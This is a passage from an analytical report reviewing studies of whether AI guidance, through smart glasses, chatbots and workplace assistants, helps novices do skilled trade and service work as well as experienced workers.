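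Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely. A system that checks every five seconds will check a one-minute step twelve times. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the step would have a 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, chance of at least one. When Chen ran Qwen3.8-Max, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a related cooking test, it raised false alarms on 52.9% of the steps that people had done correctly. Workers who hear that many false alarms will soon ignore the true ones.

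The low scores may not be permanent. Chen trained a small model on 209 cooking videos, using pairs of moments at which the same amount of time had passed but only one of the two showed a finished step. The training took about 15 hours on a graphics processor. On Ego-MC-Bench, whose videos were not in its training data, the model confirmed 59% of correct steps in time, compared with 37.9% for Qwen3.8-Max. Its mistake score was only 0.246, so it was still poor at catching errors. If so little training helps this much, part of the problem is probably a shortage of suitable examples. A firm that recorded thousands of boiler repairs could train a model for that job.

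### LabOS

Biologists already have a system, LabOS, that guides laboratory work through AR glasses. A team led by Le Cong at Stanford and Mengdi Wang at Princeton developed it with the chip company Nvidia. *LabOS* (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025) describes how the glasses show the written procedure one step at a time and send video to a server in segments of about five to ten seconds. A vision-language model compares each segment with the procedure, and the glasses display or speak corrections for errors such as a lapse in sterile technique or an incubation of the wrong length.

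That delay is fine for an incubation but would be far too slow to warn an electrician whose hand is moving towards a live terminal. The glasses weigh less than 85 grams. Their battery lasts a little over two hours, so an electrician would need several batteries to get through a day.

The team first tested general-purpose models on more than 200 videos of real experiments. Seven researchers had recorded the videos, and five experts had marked the errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.86 out of 5 for describing the procedure, and the leading models scored only about 2 for finding errors. Those models are now old. The team then trained its own models, partly on videos from the same collection. The largest detected errors with over 90% accuracy on videos the team had held back from training.

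This result is hard to compare with the dismal scores for cooking because the tests differ. The LabOS model checked for departures from a known procedure in the kind of laboratory it had trained on, and high accuracy at labelling errors in recordings doesn't show that a system will give a warning at the right moment. The difference in scores is still encouraging for a firm that repeats the same few jobs, but less so for a plumber who works in a new building every day.

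The team recorded experienced scientists as they modified cancer cells to produce more of a certain protein, then used LabOS to guide junior scientists through the same work. After one week of training with the system, the juniors achieved more than 80% efficiency, according to Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts*. Cong said he couldn't tell their results from the experts'.

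Cong is judging his own invention. Neither account includes results for juniors who spent that week with a patient colleague instead, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the glasses. The team also didn't report an unassisted test. Kourosh Darvish, a laboratory automation researcher at the University of Toronto who wasn't involved, called the direction promising and said the field needed common standards for validating such systems.

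LabOS also fits Autor's argument better than the operator argument. A junior scientist already knows how to hold a pipette and why sterility matters. Someone has chosen the procedure before the work starts, whereas a boiler engineer has to find out what is wrong before any procedure applies. The juniors could check their work by measuring how much protein the cells made, while a badly seated gasket may leak slowly for months.

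### Smart glasses at work since 2014

Businesses have heard similar promises before. Google began selling its Glass headset to the US public in 2014, stopped early the next year and brought it back for businesses in 2017. By then, consultants were promising large gains from AR at work. Lee (2026) recalls in *Taking the world by storm* that in 2016 Jayajyoti Sengupta of the consulting firm Cognizant argued that AR applications were not complicated to introduce and needed little maintenance. His main example was a Dutch warehouse where the delivery company DHL had given workers glasses that helped them find the items in an order. DHL claimed a 25% gain in efficiency.

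Even if DHL's figure was right, order picking is an unusually easy case. The warehouse's computer already has a record of where everything is, so the glasses only have to show a location and a quantity. Glasses for a repairer would have to show what is wrong with a machine.

Most industrial augmented reality pilots never spread through the companies that ran them. Google stopped selling Glass in 2023, and Microsoft ended production of HoloLens 2 in 2024. Alagusundaram (2026), in *Why Industrial Augmented Reality Pilots Failed To Scale*, attributes this less to the headsets than to the difficulty of recognising equipment, connecting to its live data and making the instructions work across a whole fleet of machines. This explanation is plausible. For a pilot, an engineer can spend a month preparing careful instructions for one pump. But the company may own 400 kinds of pump, and somebody has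 to prepare instructions for each kind and update them when the manufacturer revises it.

AI could considerably cut the cost of writing work instructions. The software company Campfire has released a preview of Spark, which turns manuals and computer models of products into work instructions. Williams (2026) explains in *Turning Company Manuals into AI Work Instructions* that experts remain responsible for checking them. Checking is quicker than writing, but an expert tired from reading hundreds of pages of fluent instructions might miss an error such as a wrong spark gap.

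The hardware has also become cheaper. *Gemini Smart Glasses Preorders Open at $395* (Blake, 2026) reports that Google and Samsung began taking orders on November 12, 2026 for glasses that run Google's Gemini models. Prices start at $395, with deliveries in the United States and South Korea due on December 10. *Useful AI* (Diaz, 2026) describes Helix, a pair of AI safety glasses for workers that Viture and Nvidia announced in June. Amazon is giving AI glasses to its delivery drivers, according to Tom's Guide's *Amazon drivers are getting AI glasses*. Glasses that guide drivers can also record them, which raises questions about monitoring.

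Some sellers openly make the operator argument, though they have an obvious interest in it. Eco News' *Smart Glasses tech helping solve critical skilled technician shortage* (2026), a promotional article, presents AI glasses as a way for less experienced workers to maintain equipment when a firm can't find enough technicians.

Tradespeople can use AI without work glasses. An electrician can photograph a circuit board and send the picture to a chatbot, as Garicano's family did with their dishwasher. Reliable figures on how many tradespeople do this are hard to find. A survey that records only whether a firm uses AI doesn't distinguish a plumber who uses it to write invoices from one who asks it why a boiler won't light, though only the second has changed how the repair is done. The best-documented uses of work glasses are in warehouses, delivery and laboratories, so live AI guidance is probably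 still rare in household repairs.

### Knowledge that isn't in the manual

The objection from tacit knowledge would remain even with better cameras and cheaper glasses. Its best-known statement comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, along a curve that depends on the angle of the lean and the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it wouldn't help anyone stay upright. Similarly, a beginner could hear a perfect description of how to seat a gasket and still tear it.

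The anthropologist Julian Orr found a different gap in instructions in *Talking about Machines* (1996), his study of the technicians who repaired Xerox photocopiers. Xerox's documentation led from a fault code through a series of tests to a repair, much as Ideal Boilers' charts do. It gave technicians steps to follow without requiring them to understand the machine, so in effect the company was already trying to make them operators.

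John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid retell one of Orr's cases in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice* (1991). The documentation didn't help a technician fix a copier because its error codes didn't match the way it kept crashing. He called in a specialist, who was baffled too. The two men began telling each other about machines they had seen misbehave in similar ways. The stories suggested tests, and the results reminded them of more stories, until they had an explanation for everything the copier was doing. Technicians then passed such stories on to colleagues, who could use them on the next strange machine. Brown and Duguid concluded that a company's official description of a job can leave out much of what makes the work succeed.

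People often cite Polanyi and Orr for the same point, but their examples create different problems for AI. Polanyi's cyclist can't explain how to balance, while Orr's technicians explained what they knew at length. Xerox hadn't written it down, and the technicians might not have thought of a particular story until a particular copier reminded them of it. A company can start recording this kind of knowledge.

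In the 1990s Xerox built a database called Eureka, to which technicians contributed repair tips that other technicians checked. An AI system could go further by searching thousands of recorded repairs for the few that resemble the current job, which is roughly what the two men did from memory. Its records would also include repairs by people who had since retired. But a record of a repair doesn't show whether it fixed the fault. If an engineer replaced the electrode and the boiler locked out again a month later, the software would wrongly count the repair as a success unless someone had linked the two visits.

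AI can also answer part of Polanyi's objection. One of his examples was a medical student learning to read chest X-rays, who at first cannot see what the experts are discussing in the images but begins to see it after some weeks. Models that learn from examples can pick up such patterns without anyone stating a rule. Cong and colleagues rely on the same idea. They record experts at work because they think critical steps often exist only in people's memories and a laboratory's unwritten habits.

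A guidance system that has learned a skill from video must still pass it on to a person, using only words, pictures and arrows. Even if a model learned exactly how hard an expert turns the screw on the fan's mounting bracket, the beginner would still have to produce that force by hand. A robot could avoid this problem by using the model's knowledge directly, which AI-directed labour can't do.

For the boiler job, records of past repairs would probably help most with diagnosis. Experienced engineers know that when a boiler won't light on a freezing morning, its condensate pipe may be frozen. Software could learn many more such patterns, including rare ones that a single engineer sees twice in a career. It could also choose which test to do first, based on what fixed similar boilers. Intermittent faults might be easier to diagnose if the boiler sent a log of its shutdowns.

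Hand work would benefit less. A camera could check that the beginner had disconnected both leads, and perhaps measure the spark gap if they held a gauge against it. It couldn't feel a thread starting to strip or see the far side of a gasket. Other sensors might detect some of these problems, and for the screw, a torque screwdriver that clicks at the right setting would be enough without any AI.

Software could read a carbon monoxide analyser through the glasses and compare the number with the permitted limit. A borderline reading is harder to judge, because it may depend on where the beginner put the probe and how long they waited. In any case, British gas law would not allow a beginner to do this work if their only knowledge of boilers came from the glasses.

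## How well do novices do trade work when instructions guide them?

With good instructions, people with no trade training can assemble ready-made parts about as fast as professionals and finish some real repairs on their first attempt. But most of the experiments below used fixed instructions prepared for one task, and only one used a general AI system as the instructor. Fixed instructions avoid the risk that an AI system might misjudge the job, but they don't help when the job differs from the one they were prepared for.

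### Novices and professionals with the same headset

*Augmented Reality for Enabling Un- and Under-Trained Individuals* (Chalhoub, Ayer and Ariaratnam, 2021) is one of the few studies that directly compare novices with professionals. The researchers gave Microsoft's HoloLens headset to people from the electrical industry, construction students, and people with no construction training or experience.

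In one task, participants assembled electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires, from pieces that a workshop had already cut and bent. The headset showed a full-size model of the finished conduit on the floor, with a number beside each piece that matched a tag on the real piece. In the other, participants stuck notes on the walls wherever the headset showed an electrical outlet. The models were fixed and involved no AI.

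| | Electrical professionals | Construction students | No construction experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to assemble the conduit | 285 seconds | 300 seconds | 276 seconds |
| Share who assembled it correctly | 89% | 61% | 71% |
| Average time to mark the outlets | 164 seconds | 114 seconds | 103 seconds |

The conduit times did not differ clearly between the groups. Two of the 18 professionals assembled the conduit incorrectly, compared with six of the 21 people with no experience. That difference could be chance, but with only about 20 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a real difference, and one this large would matter to a contractor.

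People with no experience were faster than the professionals at marking outlets but less accurate. On average their notes were about 7 centimetres too high or too low, which is outside the usual tolerance. The construction students were as accurate as the professionals, although they had done little building work. Chalhoub and colleagues suspect that the students took more care because they knew how a misplaced outlet affects later work. If so, the result supports Autor's view that guidance works best for people with some foundational training, but only weakly, because the same students did worst on the conduit.

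In earlier work by the same team, professionals who used the headset instead of paper plans assembled conduit in 45% less time and with 75% fewer mistakes, so the professionals in the table probably gained from the headset too. No novices tried the paper plans, so these results can't show whether the headset narrowed the gap between novices and professionals. The tasks also required little of what electricians know. Nobody had to bend a pipe, choose a cable or find a fault. Of the professionals, 41% had not done their assigned task in the past year.

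In the experiments in *Exploring the Role of Human Centered Augmented Reality in Construction* (Chaudhari, 2025), 219 students and 98 construction workers fitted missing pipes and conduit to partly built panels. Chaudhari tested both groups with paper drawings and with a fixed 3D model that a newer HoloLens displayed over the panel. The more detailed of two models cut the time by 17% for students and 11% for workers. It also cut the students' errors by 42%, but the workers' errors did not change significantly.

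Chaudhari counted a mistake as rework if the person noticed and corrected it, and as an error if it was still there at the end. Including both, students with paper drawings made an average of 2.6 mistakes on a panel with 12 missing parts, and workers made 2.8. The workers' experience showed in how many they corrected, about 90% compared with the students' 69%. With the detailed model, both groups made about half as many mistakes and left about 0.3 per person uncorrected.

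So experience helped the workers notice mistakes more than it helped them avoid mistakes, and the model removed most of that advantage by letting beginners compare the real pipes with the picture laid over them. A beginner fixing a boiler would have no such picture, because somebody must find the fault first. AI systems' poor performance at noticing mistakes therefore matters more there.

The effect on speed was less consistent. On the 12-part panel, students with paper instructions were 28 seconds slower than workers, and with the detailed model they were 40 seconds slower. But on a simpler panel, the gap shrank from 142 seconds to 57. Chaudhari did not compare the groups directly because they worked on different rigs in different places, so these figures are only a rough guide. The task also involved only pushing parts together, with no cutting, bending or gluing.

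### Repairing a windscreen from a script

Filling a crack in a windscreen is closer to ordinary trade work, because the repair can turn out badly and a customer would see it. *Productivity and learning effects of augmented reality head-mounted displays* (Gürerk, Bohné and Alvarez Alonso, 2025) describes an experiment on this repair at a training centre in Zaragoza, Spain. The participants were apprentices on vehicle-trade courses who had no expertise in the repair. An expert damaged each windscreen the same way, by firing a metal ball at it from a rubber band.

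An app without AI gave the apprentices a fixed sequence of steps, with three to five lines of text on each screen. Eleven of the 23 apprentices in the analysis read the steps on a small display attached to glasses, and 12 read them on a phone. Four weeks later, each apprentice repaired another windscreen with the same device. They had not known there would be a second round, and nobody had told them how well they did in the first.

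| | First repair | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Average time with headset | 49.4 minutes | 34.9 minutes |
| Average time with phone | 47.9 minutes | 40.1 minutes |
| Average quality with headset, out of 25 | 19.2 | 16.6 |
| Average quality with phone, out of 25 | 15.9 | 19.3 |

At first the headset group did better repairs than the phone group and took about as long. By the second round they were five minutes faster but no longer did better repairs. Their average score was lower than the phone group's, though the difference could be due to chance. They may have hurried, since headset users who took longer in the second round tended to do better repairs, although the statistical evidence for this is weak. A repair shop that chose the headsets only for their speed might get more complaints.

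The result has other weaknesses. The expert who scored the repairs had also handed out the devices, so he knew who had used which. Three apprentices worked side by side in each session, and a fast one could have made the others rush.

For the operator argument, how both groups performed matters more than whether they used a headset or a phone. Apprentices who were new to the repair completed it in under an hour, on average, by following text on a screen. This suggests that a firm could have beginners do some repairs without smart glasses or AI, provided that the repair is standard and somebody has already identified the damage. The quality of the work by trade standards is harder to judge, because no qualified repairer did the same job for comparison.

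The apprentices' improvement doesn't show how much they had learned either. Both groups had the instructions in both rounds, so the apprentices might have remembered the repair or become quicker at following the app. Having them repair a third windscreen without either device would have helped to separate these explanations.

### Laying bricks with ChatGPT

An experiment at Princeton University, published in 2026, tested AI as the instructor. Eight adults with little or no masonry experience each laid one row of bricks on a wall that a mason had started. Four could ask ChatGPT for help on a phone by typing, speaking or sending photographs. The other four could watch and replay a video of a mason doing the work with the same tools in the same place. A certified mason then rated the rows without knowing which help each person had.

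The ChatGPT users averaged 5.5 out of 7 for overall craftsmanship, compared with 3.75 for the video users. The gap was smaller, at 4.71 to 3.93, across everything the mason rated, including how level the bricks and how even the joints were.

Each group had only four people, so one person could change its average a lot. The best-rated ChatGPT user had considerable experience of other building work, and one of the video users had the third-highest average of all eight. The participants also built on top of one another's rows. One video user misplaced a brick, which made the job harder for the next, so the video users' scores weren't independent of each other. The result justifies a larger experiment, but it is not good evidence that a chatbot teaches bricklaying better than a video does.

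The ChatGPT users asked what a torpedo level was, how long they had before the mortar hardened and which of their tools could break a brick. The video users complained that a video couldn't answer such questions. But most of the ChatGPT users stopped consulting it once they started laying bricks, which was the hard part, and worked by eye. Only one sent a photograph of the finished work to ask whether it was right.

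Some of ChatGPT's answers were poor. It gave one person a picture of a tool held the wrong way round. It compared good mortar to peanut butter, and another person wanted a video showing how runny it should be. It also didn't mention that the bricks had one face meant to show, and the ChatGPT users did relatively badly on brick orientation. The model was GPT-4o, from 2024. A current model would probably avoid the wrong picture and might point out the brick's face, but a beginner would still have to learn how good mortar feels on a trowel.

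Three of the four ChatGPT users became less confident that they could handle unexpected situations, while nearly all the video users stayed as confident or became more so. The drop in confidence may be a good sign, because a beginner who has discovered how little they know is more likely to stop and call someone than one who feels prepared. These three also fit the description of an operator, since they had laid a decent row of bricks but doubted they could cope if the next one went wrong.

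### Welding after the guidance stops

Welding depends heavily on tacit knowledge. The welder has to hold the torch at the right distance and angle and move it at a steady speed, while looking mostly through a dark visor. In *WeldAR*, Xu, Purnamasari and colleagues (2026) tested whether a display could help beginners learn this. They built a headset into a welding helmet and fixed a tracker to the torch. The display turned red when the torch was too near or too far away, when it moved too fast or too slowly, or when either of two tilt angles was out of range. The feedback came from sensors and fixed limits, not generative AI.

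The 24 participants had no welding training. Half learned first with the live feedback and then with videos, and the other half did the reverse. With each method, they practised 28 lines of weld and then did six more without feedback. When practising with the videos, they wore the same helmet but got no live feedback.

The first unassisted test gives the cleanest comparison because nobody had yet tried the other method. Xu and colleagues measured how far each person strayed from the target ranges and put the four measures on a common scale, where 0 is the average across all the unassisted tests and a lower score is better. People who had learned with live feedback averaged −0.13, and the video learners averaged 0.63. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would arise only about 3% of the time. Most of the difference came from the speed of the torch and one of its angles.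 Live feedback showed no clear benefit for distance, and participants reported difficulty judging depth through the headset.

One video learner did exceptionally badly. Leaving that person out reduces the gap between the groups from 0.65 to 0.39 in the individual results, which use a slightly different scale. The statistical test used ranks, which limits the influence of one extreme score. Live feedback therefore probably helped, but by less than the difference between the averages.

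The second test is harder to interpret because everyone had practised another 28 lines by then. The group that began with videos took its video test first and improved later, when it had learned with the headset and had twice as much practice. The paper wrongly describes this group as getting worse when it lost the live feedback.

Even the first test has important limits. It measured how people moved the torch, not how strong their welds were, and the headset group had practised with feedback on the same four things it measured. People took the test immediately after practising, so it can't show what they would remember a week later, let alone over an apprenticeship. The researchers compared the headset with videos because videos could give everyone the same lesson, but an instructor teaching in person would have been a tougher comparison.

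Still, practising with the aid made these beginners better at welding without it, which is the opposite of never-skilling. This may be because they had to move the torch themselves, and the display only showed whether they were within the limits. Many described learning to listen to the arc or feel the torch vibrate, and six said the display became a distraction once they did. By contrast, an apprentice whose glasses name the faulty part has much less to practise.

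### Pooled results for AR training

Pooling many experiments helps with the problem of small groups. *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality* (Chinichian and Palm, 2026) cites pooled analyses in which AR training improved results by about 0.6 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AR training would do better than about 73% of people who trained in other ways. Howard and Davis, in a 2023 analysis, found an effect of 0.73 for learning procedures and 0.62 for learning facts.

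These effects would be valuable to any training college if they held up in ordinary use, but most of the evidence comes from small laboratory studies, as Chinichian and Palm, who work for an AR company, acknowledge. Few of those studies checked whether people kept the skill or could use it on a different task. The analyses Chinichian and Palm cite include medical and safety training as well as industrial work. According to the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Do augmented reality headsets help construction workers or add more work* (2026), many construction studies used scaled-down tasks, unrealistic site conditions or low-risk tools.

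The pooled figures also compare trainees who had AR only with trainees who didn't, so an employer can't tell from them whether a beginner is ready to be sent to a customer's house. A trainee can do much better than other trainees and still be far worse than a qualified electrician.

### Missing a warning light

Instructions take up attention that a worker might need for something else. Chaudhari tested this with construction workers assembling one of his panels. Ninety seconds into the task, a researcher switched on a flashing red light that stood for a gas leak. The workers knew to turn it off as soon as they noticed it.

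Workers with paper drawings reacted to the light significantly faster than those with either version of the 3D model. This comparison covers 73 workers and leaves out those who never turned the light off, so it may understate the difference. About 14% of workers with paper drawings missed the light, ignored it or forgot to turn it off, compared with 19% of those with the simpler model and 26% of those with the more detailed one. Each percentage represents only a handful of people.

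The detailed model was also the one that saved workers time on the panels, so an employer who wanted speed could pick the display that hides the most. Older workers in particular took longer to react when they used it. But none of the workers had used an AR headset before or received training with it, so some of the delay may have come from unfamiliarity and might shrink with practice.

Chinichian and Palm call this problem attentional tunnelling and recommend that firms test for it as they would for any other hazard. One of the novice welders said the display made the work feel like a game and made it easier to forget the danger. Spoken instructions would leave the view clear but would still take attention.

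On a boiler job, the warning might be a smell of gas or a scorch mark on the casing. An experienced engineer would probably notice either while thinking about something else. A beginner is less likely to recognise it, and is also busy finding the screw that the glasses have just pointed to. Chaudhari tested only experienced workers in this way, so how much worse novices would do is unknown.

### What skilled bricklayers gained

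Skill levelling also depends on how much a tool helps experts. The International Union of Bricklayers and Allied Craftworkers has tried AR with skilled members, in a project with the architecture firm Skidmore, Owings & Merrill and several universities. The headset showed where each brick should go in walls with complicated shapes. In early results, the bricklayers built more accurately but no faster, according to BAC Journal's *IMI/IMTEF Explore Augmented Reality Bricklaying to Unleash Creative Masonry Design* (2025). The union's journal gives no figures, and both the union and the architects would like such walls to become popular.

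The professionals who assembled conduit saved 45% of their time, while the bricklayers saved none. The likeliest explanation is that the two groups spend their time differently. Someone assembling ready-made conduit spends much of the job working out from a drawing which piece goes where, and a headset removes most of that work. A bricklayer spends much of the job spreading mortar and setting bricks, which the headset can't do. If this is right, guidance will save the most time in jobs that involve a lot of reading and little handwork, whoever does them.

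Dave Donkin, a regional director of the union's training fund, described the work as placing each brick in "a predetermined destination". Somebody else has decided where the brick goes, so in one respect the bricklayer has become more like an operator. Yet the union sees the headset as a way for its members to build walls that would otherwise be too difficult. No novices tried the same walls, so the trial can't show whether they could have built them.

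### Varied jobs and qualified tradespeople

None of these experiments compared novices guided by AI with qualified tradespeople on varied, real jobs. The professionals who took part mostly fitted ready-made parts together with the help of fixed models. In the one experiment where AI gave the instructions, a professional judged the novices' work but did not do the task alongside them. Researchers have measured levelling more directly in other occupations, such as customer support, where software already records each worker's performance.

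A fair test for heating engineers could use twenty training boilers with different faults. Beginners and registered engineers would work on them with and without AI guidance, and none would know the faults in advance. A few boilers should have a fault that isn't in the manual, and at least one should be unsafe and need to be left off. The examiners would run each boiler for several weeks afterwards and count any repair that didn't last as a failure. They would also count how often the beginners called a qualified person, since an employer would have to pay for that help.

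## Does AI help less skilled workers more than skilled ones?

In customer support and taxi driving, AI advice has helped weaker workers most, while the best workers gained little or got slightly worse. Among small business owners in Kenya, the weaker half did worse with AI advice and the stronger half probably did better. The most likely reason is that the Kenyan owners needed much more judgement to turn the advice into a good result.

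### Ratios and gaps

Suppose an expert finishes 10 jobs a day and a novice finishes 5. A researcher can measure the gap by dividing one number by the other or by subtracting, and the two methods can lead to different conclusions about whether AI has narrowed it.

| | Expert | Novice | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| AI helps the novice most | 10.5 | 7 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
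| AI raises both by 20% | 12 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| AI raises the expert by 20% and the novice by 30% | 12 | 6.5 | 1.85 | 5.5 |

When both improve by 20%, the ratio stays at 2 but the gap grows from 5 jobs to 6. In the last row, the ratio falls but the gap still grows, so a firm could truthfully report either levelling or widening.

The ratio of the expert's output to the novice's matters more to an employer who is deciding whom to hire. If the expert costs 320 a day and does 10 jobs, and the novice costs 160 and does 5, each job costs 32 whoever does it. Once AI raises their output to 10.5 and 7 jobs, the expert's jobs cost about 30 each and the novice's about 23. The gap in jobs per day matters more when something other than wages limits how much work the firm can do. A firm with only three vans, for example, loses several jobs a day for every van it gives to a novice instead of an expert.

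Researchers usually sort workers by their recent results, which partly reflect chance. Some workers at the bottom have just had a bad month and would improve without any help, while some at the top have been lucky. The gap between the groups would narrow even if the AI did nothing, so a study needs to compare them with similar workers who don't use AI.

### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied a large software company as it introduced an AI assistant for its support agents, who answer technical questions from small American businesses by chat. Most agents worked in the Philippines. A chat took about 40 minutes, and agents spent much of that time diagnosing the problem. The assistant's developer built it by further training a GPT model from OpenAI on the company's past chats, with labels marking the work of top performers. The assistant suggested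 replies and linked to technical documents, but agents could ignore it.

The data cover 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 got the assistant, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Agents who got it resolved 15% more problems an hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36% and the most skilled fifth did not improve, so the gap between them narrowed. Less experienced agents also gained more. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. The assistant did not increase the number of problems resolved an hour by agents with over a year's experience.

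The most skilled agents also resolved a slightly smaller share of customer problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the advice distracted these agents or tempted them to send an adequate reply instead of writing a better one.

Managers decided who got the assistant and when, so this was not a randomised trial. In a small pilot, about half of 50 workers were chosen at random to get it, and the average gains were similar. The researchers also found that the best agents' output did not fall back after the assistant arrived, as it would have if those agents had just been lucky beforehand.

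The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems. It shortened chats by about 10% for the most common topics, such as payroll and passwords, by 14% for fairly uncommon ones and by 11% for the rarest. It was most useful for problems that were well covered in its training data but unfamiliar to the agent. Even new agents can reset a password, and the training data had few examples of the rarest problems. When there were too few, the assistant made no suggestion.

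The assistant sometimes broke down for a few minutes or hours, which gave the researchers a rough test of how agents worked without it. During these outages, agents who had used it for only a month were hardly faster than before they had it. Agents who had used it for three months were faster, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely from the start. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* presents this as a sign that the system did not deskill the workforce, though it is evidence against skill decay rather than against deskilling.

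This evidence is fairly weak. Chats were 15 to 25% shorter during breakdowns than before the assistant arrived, but only 10 to 15% shorter when it was working. Losing the assistant is unlikely to have made people faster, so the breakdowns probably coincided with easier chats. The researchers also knew only how long these chats lasted, not whether the agents solved the problem.

### A randomised trial at Alibaba

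*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had a stronger design. For four weeks in early 2024, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba gave an assistant built on its Qwen language models to about half of 5,940 customer service agents, chosen at random. All the agents had less than a year's experience. The assistant suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. The table shows the effects for agents grouped by their customer ratings before the trial.

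| Agents' earlier ratings | Time to identify the problem | Customer rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 6.4% shorter | 0.81 higher |
| Second fifth | 10.4% shorter | 0.19 higher |
| Middle fifth | 10.9% shorter | 0.08 higher |
| Fourth fifth | 7.1% shorter | No clear change |
| Highest fifth | 3.9% shorter | 0.28 lower |

The assistant greatly narrowed the gap in ratings between the best and worst agents, but only slightly narrowed the gap in how fast they identified a problem. It also had no clear average effect on how many customers came back within three days about the same problem. The weakest agents' customers were happier, but they came back about as often. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant didn't give agents any new powers to settle a complaint. Similarly, a heating firm's customers could be happy with a beginner guided by AI even if their boilers locked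 out again a week later.

The estimate may overstate the gain for the weakest agents. Their average rating with the assistant rose from 2.18 to 2.98, which is almost exactly the estimated effect. This implies that equally low-rated agents without the assistant hardly recovered, which would be surprising if some had just had a bad month. The loss among the best agents has some separate support, because slightly more of their customers came back.

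Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the best agents' routine. Agents often handle two or three chats at once, and the best ones seem to have spent more time away from each chat, working in others, when they used the assistant. They also replied 9% more slowly. An electrician who works on one job at a time wouldn't have this problem, but it could affect an office expert who helps several beginners at once.

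### Taxi drivers in Yokohama

Taxi driving is closer to a trade, because drivers use the advice while they do physical work. Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, studied 520 drivers in Yokohama, Japan, who could use an app called AI Navi for free in December 2019. The app forecast demand from recent taxi journeys, without using a language model, and showed a route on which the driver was likely to find a passenger. Drivers spent 58% of their working time looking for passengers, so a better route could save them a lot of time.

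Drivers spent 5.1% less time searching for passengers with the app on. Kanazawa and colleagues ranked drivers by how quickly they had found passengers in the previous two months. The slowest third saved 7.4%, the middle third 6.1% and the fastest third almost nothing. Without the app, the slowest third took about 67% longer than the fastest to find a passenger in similar conditions, and the app reduced this to about 55%. The researchers measure this gap on a logarithmic scale and report that it narrowed by 14%.

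Most of the gap therefore remained. Good drivers also know to stop at the front of the queue at a red light, where people can see the taxi, and to avoid following another empty taxi, but the app didn't help with either.

Drivers chose when to switch the app on, and did so in only 5% of searches, usually when passengers were scarce. Searches with the app took longer on average (15.6 minutes) than searches without it (11.7). To allow for this, the researchers compared searches by the same driver and adjusted for the district, date and hour. They also predicted when a driver would want help from where the previous passenger got out, which the driver doesn't choose. Both methods gave nearly the same time saving. But only about 3,100 searches used the app, and the estimate for the fastest drivers is too imprecise to rule out a modest gain.

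The better half of drivers followed about 64% of the suggested routes and the weaker half about 62%, so ignoring the advice does not explain why the fastest drivers missed out. A more serious limit is that taxis compete for the same passengers. If every driver used the app, some of the time one driver saved would come at another's expense. Boiler repair is different because one correct repair doesn't make anyone else's harder.

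In the University of Tokyo's *AI narrows the productivity gap* (2025), Yasutora Watanabe, one of the researchers, says that AI can be a "deskilling" technology, by which he means that it levels skill between workers. Everyone who used the AI app already knew how to drive a taxi, and their job stayed the same.

### Writing tasks and business decisions

AI has levelled skill most when it could do the task itself. Autor's lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describe a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang with 453 professionals. Each completed two writing tasks, and some could use ChatGPT for the second. Among those without ChatGPT, people who scored one point higher on the first task scored, on average, 0.41 points higher on the second. Among those with it, the difference was only 0.14 points, so people's own writing ability mattered much less.

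But a third of the ChatGPT users submitted its first answer unchanged, and those who edited it got no better grades, so the experiment was largely comparing texts written by ChatGPT. Cruces and colleagues found a similar effect in 2026, when 1,174 adults in Argentina worked on a business problem. More educated people outscored less educated people by 0.55 standard deviations without AI and by 0.14 with it. Many of the AI users in this study also copied the whole answer, including 70% of the less educated ones.

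These results are a poor guide to physical work, because a beginner who gets an answer from AI still has to do the job by hand. Programming is only slightly closer to physical work, since software can write the code too. The Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* reports that recent hires at Microsoft gained more than other developers from GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code.

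Running a small business is very different, because the owner has to choose among suggestions and then carry them out. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 Kenyan business owners, who ran restaurants, poultry farms, internet cafés and other businesses. They randomly gave some owners a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. The others got written business guides, which they hardly used.

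On average, the assistant had no clear effect on revenues and profits. The researchers had planned in advance to compare owners whose businesses had been doing better than the median with those whose businesses had been doing worse. The final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant made the weaker half do nearly 10% worse and may have made the stronger half do over 15% better.

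Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice. The assistant gave three to five suggestions per question, and the average owner received nearly two dozen in all. Weaker owners more often chose generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising. Stronger owners found changes that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that "you need expertise as a complement to AI access".

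That explanation is plausible but less certain than the difference in results, because it comes from an exploratory analysis of messages and survey answers. Struggling owners may also lack money or a good location rather than judgement, and might cut prices because they can't afford to do anything else. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that cheap advice doesn't always help the weakest performers most.

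The Kenyan result also counts against a model by Ide and Talamàs, which extends Garicano's account of workers who pass hard problems to specialists. In their model, AI that only gives advice mainly helps the least knowledgeable people, while AI that can work alone mainly helps the most knowledgeable, who can direct it. The model therefore implies that smart glasses, which only give advice, would level skill. But the Kenyan assistant also only gave advice, and it did not level skill. Autor, who describes the model, calls it "profoundly reductive".

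### When AI narrows the gap

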